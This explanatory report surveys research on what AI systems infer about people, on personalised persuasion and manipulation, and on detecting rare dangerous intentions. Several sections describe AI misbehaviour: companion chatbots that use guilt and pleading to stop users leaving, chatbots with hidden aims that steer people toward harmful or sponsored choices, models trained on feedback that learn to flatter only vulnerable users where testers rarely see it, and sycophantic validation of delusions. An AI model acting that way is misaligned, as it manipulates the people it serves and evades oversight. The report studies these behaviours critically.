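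Exposing someone's feelings isn't harmful in every setting. El-Tawil and colleagues want better estimates of self-reported feeling partly for mental health care, where a patient might choose to share them with a clinician. Under contextual integrity, sending the same estimates to the patient's employer would violate the patient's privacy even if they were perfectly accurate.

Current tools are imperfect, so they can harm the same person in two ways. A program may reveal her irritation one day and report irritation she doesn't feel the next. When it is wrong, she has little evidence against it except her own word, which the people using the program may already have decided not to rely on.

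## What can an AI assistant work out from a person's words and computer use?

Language models can often work out where people live, how old they are and what they do for a living from messages that never mention these facts. These facts are usually easy to check, unlike feelings. Assistants that also watch a person's screen can infer why she does things, but these inferences are much harder to verify.

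### Facts from harmless remarks

In an invented example, a woman posts three remarks online over a few months. She complains that the Outer Circle was packed on her way to work. She mentions that her rent has gone up to £1,200, half of what she takes home. Later she wonders who will look after her boys over the September weekend. Glasgow's Subway has an Inner Circle and an Outer Circle, and the September weekend is a holiday for the city's schools. A language model trained on text about both can infer that she lives in or near Glasgow, takes home about £2,400 a month and has at least two sons, probably of school age. On their own, the holiday would fit several other Scottish towns and the rent most British cities.

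Some of these inferences are weaker than others. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) analyse a post by someone stuck in traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" before Maghrib, the Islamic sunset prayer. The writer paid 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milky tea, and remembers coming home from school to watch the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. The researchers conclude that the writer lives in Qatar, is probably a Muslim man and is about 28 to 33. The place name, the drink and the price all support Qatar. But they infer that the writer is a man only from the idea that men buy more roadside tea, and anyone living in Doha, Muslim or not, might use a prayer to tell the time. They also assume the writer was 10 to 15 in 2010, which gives an age of about 26 to 31 in 2026, slightly younger than their estimate.

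To test attribute inference, researchers collect pairs (u, t), where u is a user and t is the text that user wrote. For each attribute a, such as location, they know the true value but hide it from the model. They put t into a fixed prompt that asks for a guess, and the model returns one or more values in order of likelihood. Then:

- top-1 accuracy for a = users whose first guess is right ÷ users tested
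- top-3 accuracy for a = users with a right answer among the first three guesses ÷ users tested

If someone lives in Qatar and the model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, the answer counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy but right for top-3. The two scores can differ widely. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 make guesses from texts that a tool had rewritten to hide the clues. Its first guess was right 27% of the time, and one of its first three was right 56% of the time. Top-3 accuracy means nothing for an attribute with only two recorded values, such as gender in most of these tests, because three guesses can cover both.

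### Accuracy on invented and real people

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a language model could infer personal attributes such as location, income and education from public Reddit profiles in a single pass. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with GPT-4o on SynthPAI, a collection of invented users with eight labelled attributes. GPT-4o was right 88.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues got 70.6% with the same model and collection, using prompts from the 2023 study. The gap probably comes from how the two teams chose test cases and marked answers. For example, Khan and colleagues accepted any age range that contained the true age.

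Khan and colleagues also tested their own program, which links each guess to the posts behind it, on 208 real Reddit users, after removing comments that directly gave away the answer. The program was right about age for 80.8% of users and about sex for 88.5%. For a typical user, it cited about 3% of the comments as evidence. A language model given only those comments still got 52% of the answers right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

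The best evidence from conversations with an assistant comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, guess these traits from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, averaged across the possible answers and weighted by how common each answer was.

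| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Conventional program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model typically needed only the first 5% of a person's history to infer their country and gender. Country was easy partly because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and some local slang and currencies remained in the messages. The model was barely better than a conventional program at inferring age.

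A subgroup of 212 Indian volunteers also shared their search and viewing histories. The model's predictions from ChatGPT messages scored 0.78 for education and 0.71 for religion, but 0.56 for income and 0.52 for how people had voted. Google searches were better evidence of income (0.62), and YouTube searches were better evidence of religion (0.83). The model scored 0.88 for gender, but always answering "male" would have scored 0.74 because 174 of the 212 volunteers were men.

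The ranking also depends on the test. Yan and colleagues tested a small model from 2023 on invented texts and found that it was right about place of birth 84% of the time, location 74%, income 51%, age 36% and education 16%. Education was the hardest attribute in that test, although it was among the easiest for the Indian volunteers. In most of these tests, models infer location and birthplace well, while age and income are usually difficult.

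Invented texts may also make the task too easy. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that 88% of synthetic conversations disclosed the speaker's age, compared with 47% in HOPE, a collection of counselling conversations. Income relative to the poverty line came up in 10% of the synthetic conversations and 3% of those in HOPE. A model writing a fictional person's messages has to convey a given profile, which real people have no reason to do.

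### Who gets the wrong profile

The errors in the ChatGPT study followed stereotypes. The model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it treated questions about software or finance as a sign of a male user. Overall, it was right about gender for 76% of people, compared with 66% if it had always answered "male". It did not identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group, and it placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in Pakistan. It tended to treat fluent English and technical skill as signs that someone was American or British.

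A woman in Lahore who asks about Linux in good English may therefore end up in an advertiser's records as an American man. Zaman and Garimella argue that users who fit the model's assumptions lose their privacy, while those who don't are misrepresented.

Newer models can make similar mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged writers' ages on texts chosen as exceptions to the usual link between formal prose and older writers. The study used only three texts, so it can show that the error happens but not how common it is.

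### What an assistant reveals when it writes for someone

An assistant that remembers its user can also reveal private facts to other people without stating them. Suppose a man with diabetes asks his assistant to arrange a work trip, and the assistant requests a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The travel coordinator can guess the diagnosis. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with five current models.

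The researchers invented ten people and wrote a memory for each, made up of 27 ordinary statements about the person's background, preferences and recent activities. They then added three statements that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as a note about the supplies listed on a tax form. The ten attributes were type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. The model used this memory to answer one of ten routine requests, such as a message about a conference hotel or a company dinner. The researchers left out implausible pairings, such as pregnancy for a man, which left 950 combinations of person, attribute and request.

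Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and made up to three guesses at private facts about the sender. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often it named the attribute after reading replies written without the three sensitive statements. They counted only cases where the assistant could complete the task without acting on the sensitive information. They collected five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute.

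The researchers asked the models for a personalised reply, both with and without an added instruction not to overshare sensitive information. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without that instruction first, then the percentage with it.

| Model | Reply named the attribute | First guess right | One of three guesses right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 → 0.0 | 35.8 → 21.0 | 40.8 → 25.2 | 95.1 → 94.8 |
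| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 → 0.9 | 23.5 → 14.6 | 26.1 → 16.2 | 90.9 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 → 0.0 | 16.6 → 13.0 | 19.4 → 16.3 | 92.0 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 → 2.9 | 53.7 → 23.9 | 55.7 → 27.4 | 97.5 → 96.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 → 14.7 | 59.7 → 33.4 | 61.3 → 37.4 | 97.1 → 94.8 |

The models completed nearly as many tasks with the warning as without it. The warning almost entirely stopped three of the models from naming the attribute, but a reader could still guess it in 16% to 25% of cases. Many of the remaining clues came from small requests that the task didn't require, such as asking for less salt, a seat near the toilet or a return before sundown on Friday.

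Two other changes helped little. When GPT-6.1 Sol did more reasoning before it replied, it named the attribute less often under the ordinary instructions (4.9% at high effort, compared with 18.1% at low), but with the warning, the first guess was right in 21% to 25% of cases at every level of effort. Deleting the name of the condition from the assistant's memory made almost no difference with the warning (20.6% compared with 21.0%), because the model could still work it out from details such as insulin and glucose monitors. Huang and colleagues suggest having a separate program check each reply, or giving the assistant only the memories it needs for the task, but they tested neither.

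These figures probably overstate the risk of sending a single message to an ordinary reader. A real assistant sends one reply, whereas the test counted the worst of five. The guessing model was also told to look for private facts. A hotel clerk is unlikely to do that, although software that screens incoming messages might. The test did not penalise wrong guesses, but they can do harm too. For example, a colleague could conclude that someone who asks for a low-salt meal has high blood pressure, when she may just dislike salt.

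### From facts to motives

A general user model is a running list of statements about one person that a program builds by watching her use a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program. One model turns screenshots into a written account of what was on the screen and what she did. A filter based on contextual integrity then tries to block anything she wouldn't expect the system to record, such as a bank password. A language model uses the rest to propose statements about her, each with a reason, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and an estimate of how soon it will go out of date. The program then looks up related statements it made earlier and revises them.

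The revision step can turn a record of a passing state into a claim about a lasting trait. In the researchers' example, the program recorded, with a confidence of 6, that someone looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the same person sent a colleague ice cream recipes during a meeting, the program revised the statement to say that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

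To test the method, 18 people each gave the program 200 of their emails and marked a sample of its statements as right or wrong. They judged 76% correct, including every statement with a confidence of 10. Two simpler versions scored 73% and 74%, so the full version's extra components improved accuracy only slightly. Those components were mainly meant to improve the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The full version scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the version without retrieval. But giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so the program's confidence scores were only slightly more informative than the average.

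Many of the correct statements were also rather obvious, such as that someone knew investments could lose money. Zhao and colleagues' method, Behavior Latticing, aims to infer less obvious motives from screenshots. A language model searches each day's observations for groups that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. The program then repeats this step on the motives from different days, which helps to separate lasting patterns from those tied to one situation.

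Nine people rated the accuracy of their inferred motives at 1.30 on a scale from −3 to +3, and that of statements from a general user model at 1.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to show that the methods are equally accurate. The participants thought the motives revealed more about who they were (1.17, compared with −0.37). In a separate test, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored higher for meeting people's underlying needs than actions based only on the task (4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84), but both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

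Tempo, a system that Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, describe, tries to infer a person's long-term goals. The user first answers twelve questions about her roles, routines and priorities. The system then works upwards from screenshots in four levels:

- single operations, such as searching for "Gareth Bale retirement"
- actions, such as following up on a conversation about football
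- activities, which are recurring groups of actions with a common motive
- "strivings", or long-term goals that several activities may serve

The user can rewrite, move, merge or delete what the system inferred, and the system has to keep those changes when it updates the rest. Sapkota and colleagues consider this necessary because the same behaviour can serve many different goals. Once, while one of the researchers was dealing with messages about ethics approval and a paper, Tempo inferred that he was trying to build social capital in his field, but he was just doing the paperwork.

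After a week of use, 14 people rated 80% of the inferred goals as at least somewhat accurate, with a mean of 1.25 on the same scale from −3 to +3. Versions without the questionnaire or the four levels were about as accurate (79%). The questionnaire helped the goals match people's priorities, but it also caused errors. One participant responded, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." The system also merged unrelated activities that happened around the same time and gave too much weight to work, probably because people used their computers mostly for work.

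One participant in the general user model study said people should use the model's statements "instead of asking for zodiac signs". However, people often accept vague descriptions of themselves, including horoscopes, as accurate, and a goal as broad as preserving family connections would suit many people. Researchers could check for this effect by mixing in goals inferred from someone else's screen. If participants rated those nearly as high as their own, the 80% figure would be weak evidence that the system had understood anyone in particular.

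### Personality from word counts

Companies have sold personality profiles based on how people write. IBM's Personality Insights service, for example, scored people's traits from their emails or tweets until the company withdrew it in 2021. Published research suggests that such scores contain some information, but not much about any one person.

*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled 31 samples totalling 85,724 people. It compared five broad personality traits, such as extraversion, with how often people used 52 categories of words, such as words for negative feelings. When people rated their own personality, the strongest correlations between a trait and a word category were only 0.08 to 0.14. Together, the 52 categories explained an average of 5.1% of the variation in personality.

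That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 between the best combination of word counts and the trait. If both follow a bell curve, a program could use the words to correctly guess whether someone is above or below average on the trait about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A link this weak may still be useful to a company that sends millions of adverts, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to hire.

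Word categories explained far more of the variation in personality ratings, 38.5%, when the ratings came from other people. By the same calculation, the program would be right about 71% of the time. Observers may base their impressions partly on a person's words, so a program that counts those words can predict the impression without knowing much about the person. Speech programs had the same advantage when they matched observers' emotion labels.

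These results come from counting words. Language models also use context and meaning, so they could do better. To show that a model does better, a company would have to compare the model's personality scores with questionnaire results from people whose data it had not used in training.

Predicting behaviour from inferred personality is less accurate still, because personality is also only weakly related to behaviour. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with buying a certain product, and a person's words are informative about the purchase only because they reveal the trait. Multiplying 0.3 by the correlation between words and trait, 0.23, gives a correlation between words and purchase of about 0.07. A seller would usually learn more from what the person bought last month.

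## Does knowing more about a person make manipulation more effective?

A person's inferred personality doesn't predict well what they will buy, but a seller might still use it to persuade them to buy. In experiments so far, giving chatbots personal information has usually made them only slightly better at changing people's opinions. Hidden aims and well-timed appeals have had larger effects on what people do, and some of those appeals didn't require a personal profile.

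### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Persuasion, in its broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation avoids or weakens that examination, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. Coercion instead takes options away, as when a robber with a knife demands a wallet without needing to convince the victim that he should have it.

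Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that the influence has to be hidden, so that the person doesn't realise someone is steering her, or how. On a rival account, manipulation exploits a weakness such as guilt or loneliness, and can do so openly. Robert Noggle's idea that a manipulator puts people into a "faulty mental state" is close to this view.

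The two accounts disagree about a companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" The user can see that the chatbot is trying to keep her, so little is hidden, but any effect the plea has comes through guilt or pity. They also disagree about a shopping assistant that describes a book accurately but recommends it only because the publisher paid. That influence is hidden, though it may not exploit any weakness. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing between the accounts by treating hiddenness, exploited weakness and personal targeting as features that an attempt at influence can have to different degrees, without requiring all three.

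### From a heartbeat to a changed opinion

People who fear that behavioural signals will make manipulation more effective assume that a system can infer someone's state, choose a tactic to suit it, and thereby change that person's decision. The first step is doubtful when the state is a feeling, because programs' inferences often don't match what people say they feel.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested all three steps together. Twenty-four people wore virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held. In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the signals had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In the other two, it received neither.

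In a preliminary test, the model appeared to carry out the second step. Four researchers compared replies without knowing how the model produced them. They saw adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the signals. This shows that the model changed its replies, but not that it identified anyone's emotion correctly.

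In the first two conversations of the main experiment, participants didn't know that the chatbot might receive their signals. They rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received them and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

The difference is large, but the signals may not have caused it. The chatbot was also told to adapt to them, and it became more assertive. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. A better control would give the chatbot the same instruction with another person's heartbeat. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the instruction rather than from knowing anything about the listener. The sample was also small. The average extra movement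 was estimated at 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07.

### Why experiments on personalisation disagree

More studies have tested the use of personal information that people provide themselves. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to suit people's psychological profiles. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), these messages seemed more persuasive than unpersonalised ones and had a greater effect on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

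A 2025 experiment with 900 people, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with human debaters. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it, and gives GPT-4's success rate as 64.4%. These appear to be the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The 64.4% describes how GPT-4 compared with human debaters, not the share of people who changed their minds.

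*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gain in a much larger study. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK took part, and 19 models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. In the simplest form of personalisation, the model received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. In two others, the researchers also used nine facts such as age, gender and party to train the models or to select their replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

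Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The debate figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal information to people without it, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's skill at debating. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without the information, but even the models without it could learn about people during conversations that averaged seven turns. Their result therefore shows what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal. A profile might matter more in an advert, because the reader can't reply. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also suggests that the findings may conflict because researchers used personal information in different ways.

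The accuracy of the profile also matters. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants saw six short charity appeals, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could give away part of a ten-cent bonus. The writers tailored some appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others to roughly the opposite profile. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Correct personalisation made appeals more effective in the second experiment, and wrong personalisation made them less effective in the first. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages can therefore make personalisation look more useful than it is, because part of the gap comes from the harm done by the mismatch.

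These four studies took facts about people from their own answers. A company that inferred the same facts would often get them wrong. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, for example, the language model recognised only half of the women as women, so a persuader relying on it would send many women appeals meant for men.

Matching the tactic to the person may also add little if one tactic works best on most people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies for making a model persuasive, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide information worked best, while the moral appeals did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. The study reports averages, so some people may still have responded better to another approach.

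Shen and colleagues tested whether a profile helps to predict who will change their mind. They gave four language models the transcripts of 1,035 conversations and each person's starting belief on a 100-point scale, and asked them to predict the person's belief afterwards. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographics and personality scores raised it for one model, from 0.38 to 0.42, and made almost no difference for the other three. Even the best model's predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average, while always predicting no change would have been wrong by 15.7, the average size of the change. A persuader using these predictions to choose targets would do only slightly better than one who ignored them.

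### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots hidden aims in conversations about financial and emotional decisions. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, participants shifted towards harmful options, and a hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. In Shen and colleagues' own experiment, people asked GPT-4o everyday questions about topics such as investing or loneliness. Their odds of moving towards a harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

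A shopping experiment provides clearer evidence about choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five recent models. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these suited the readers no better than the others. Afterwards they asked the readers whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of the books readers named that were sponsored, counting readers who noticed nothing as zero.

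| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

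Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placement alone made little difference, but active persuasion nearly tripled the share. Persuasion was less effective when concealed, but it still worked much better than placement.

The two accounts of manipulation also differ on the labelled version. The warning and labels removed most of what was hidden, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be due to chance. If influence is manipulative because it is hidden, the labelled chatbot was mostly just advertising. On the rival account, whether it was manipulative depends on whether it persuaded people by describing the books well or by exploiting a weakness.

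The readers didn't seem to regret their choices much. Between 30% and 39% kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no reliable difference between the versions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. But an unsuitable e-book does the reader little harm, and people might react differently to a bad loan. The experiment also didn't vary what the chatbot knew about each reader, so it doesn't show whether a profile would have strengthened the effect of a hidden aim.

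Akbulut and colleagues studied higher-stakes subjects with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers separately measured propensity, how often the model tried manipulative tactics, and efficacy, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They measured behaviour by asking people to do things such as sign a petition or stake a bonus on an investment.

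In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had asked it to, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds and getting them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. The model was most effective in the investment conversations, where both versions led more people to stake money. It was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

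Using manipulative tactics more often therefore didn't reliably produce more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though the model may have used them more often on people who were already resisting. Efficacy also includes any change produced by good arguments, so it doesn't measure manipulation alone. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work, but the worry about inferred states is mostly about those techniques.

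### Apps that recognise a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. They provide the clearest case of a system using a person's inferred intention against them. The app can infer that a user is about to leave from a message such as "I'm going to head off now", without a camera or a personality profile.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. They then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, collecting 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

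| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer, hinting at something they would miss, and writing as if the chatbot were physically holding them back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave without these tactics.

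To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
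| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to write more in reply to all five manipulative messages. People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

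In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. Everyone received the same words, which exploited a common weakness when the person had revealed an intention to leave. The experiments don't show how much the timing contributed, because nobody received the same message in the middle of a chat. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

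Users' anger won't reliably discourage companies from using these tactics. When 1,137 other people read the exchanges, the arm-grabbing and pleading replies made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, didn't.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies. A model can learn them from training that rewards users' approval or the time they spend chatting. After each reply, the training process records a reward, such as a thumbs-up or another minute of chat, then makes the model more likely to give replies that received higher rewards in similar conversations. The conversations contain clues about the users, so the model can learn to reply differently to a lonely person without anyone labelling her as lonely.

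An invented example shows why training might favour manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of flattery 50% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. A model that gives everyone honest advice gets approval 79.0% of the time, and one that flatters everyone gets it 50.8% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise approval to 80.2% by flattering only the susceptible users. In this example, flattery increases overall approval only if the model knows enough about users to target it. Targeted flattery would also be hard to detect, because a tester who sampled conversations at random would see it in only about one in fifty.

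Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern when they trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved acceptably with the rest. Simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones, so the result shows that models can learn to do this, but not how common it is in products. In one related incident, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after the chatbot began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Watchdog*).

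Hackenburg and colleagues later ran a test with real people, although they were deliberately trying to make models persuasive. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For the open models they tested, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points. The chosen replies also contained more factual claims. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, even though the reward was for changing beliefs, not for making false statements.

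When the researchers also gave the selecting model personal data, the gain was less than one point. That is reassuring about the average person, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on a small vulnerable group. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved 0.43 points further, or that 2% of people moved about 21 points further and the rest moved no further. To tell these apart, researchers would have to identify potentially vulnerable people before the experiment and report their results separately.

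### Do warnings help people resist?

Warnings don't always change what people do, as the "Sponsored" labels showed. Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing before the third conversation. Participants then rated the chatbot as much less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. Every participant got the warning halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the ratings.

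A more detailed warning worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which tested a chat window that labels manipulative tactics as they appear, highlights the wording and explains what hidden aim it may serve. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful aim, and those who saw the warnings shifted 78% less towards that aim than those who didn't. The explanations may have helped, since a "Sponsored" label doesn't show how the chatbot is trying to influence the reader. The outcomes also differed, because choosing a sponsored book that sounds good can be reasonable, whereas the advice in this experiment served a harmful aim.

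Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared four kinds of warning in an experiment with 150 people, who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. A separate program checked the conversation for tactics such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple alert when the program detected a tactic reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the alert, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from the rate without warnings. Explaining the tactics beforehand didn't reliably help either.

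People who resisted the manipulation did not necessarily recognise it. Overall, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and this was true of most people in every group, including the one with simple alerts. Flattery was especially hard to notice. People flagged it only 4% of the time, but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

Automatic detectors may also correctly identify a guilt trip that has no effect on the user but miss a friendly suggestion that changes her mind. Shen and colleagues scored their 1,035 conversations with nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion, and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

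False alarms can also do harm by discrediting good advice. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment faced a manipulative chatbot, so the 78% reduction doesn't show whether the warnings would also turn people against an honest one. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 37.4% of replies are manipulative, as in the audit of goodbyes, about 9% of its alerts will be wrong. On an ordinary assistant where only 1% of replies are manipulative, about 85% will be wrong, and users may soon learn to ignore them.

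## Can dangerous intentions be detected without watching everyone?

Very few people are planning to attack someone, so a system that looks for them has to check a huge number of people who aren't. Even an accurate detector will then be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### The arithmetic of a rare intention

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 intends to hurt someone, and a detector is right 99% of the time, both for people who have that intention and for people who don't. Among a million people, 100 have the intention, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people, so only about 1 in 100 of the people it flags has the intention.

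A second check helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows how many of the same million people are flagged by every check.

| Checks, each 99% accurate | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99% |
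| Two, but the second confirms half of the first one's false flags | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

It is hard to make a reviewer's judgment independent of the program's. If both read the same message, both may mistake a dark joke for a threat. Separate evidence, such as a bag search or a check for threats sent to the supposed victim, is more likely to expose the mistake.

Checking fewer people also helps. Suppose police use the detector only on people whom someone has already reported for making threats, and 1 in 20 of them has the intention. About 84% of the people flagged by a single check would then have the intention. But this approach misses anyone whom nobody has reported.

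A flag can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. If p is the probability that the flag is right, acting does more good than harm when:

p × benefit of acting on a real case > (1 − p) × harm to someone wrongly flagged

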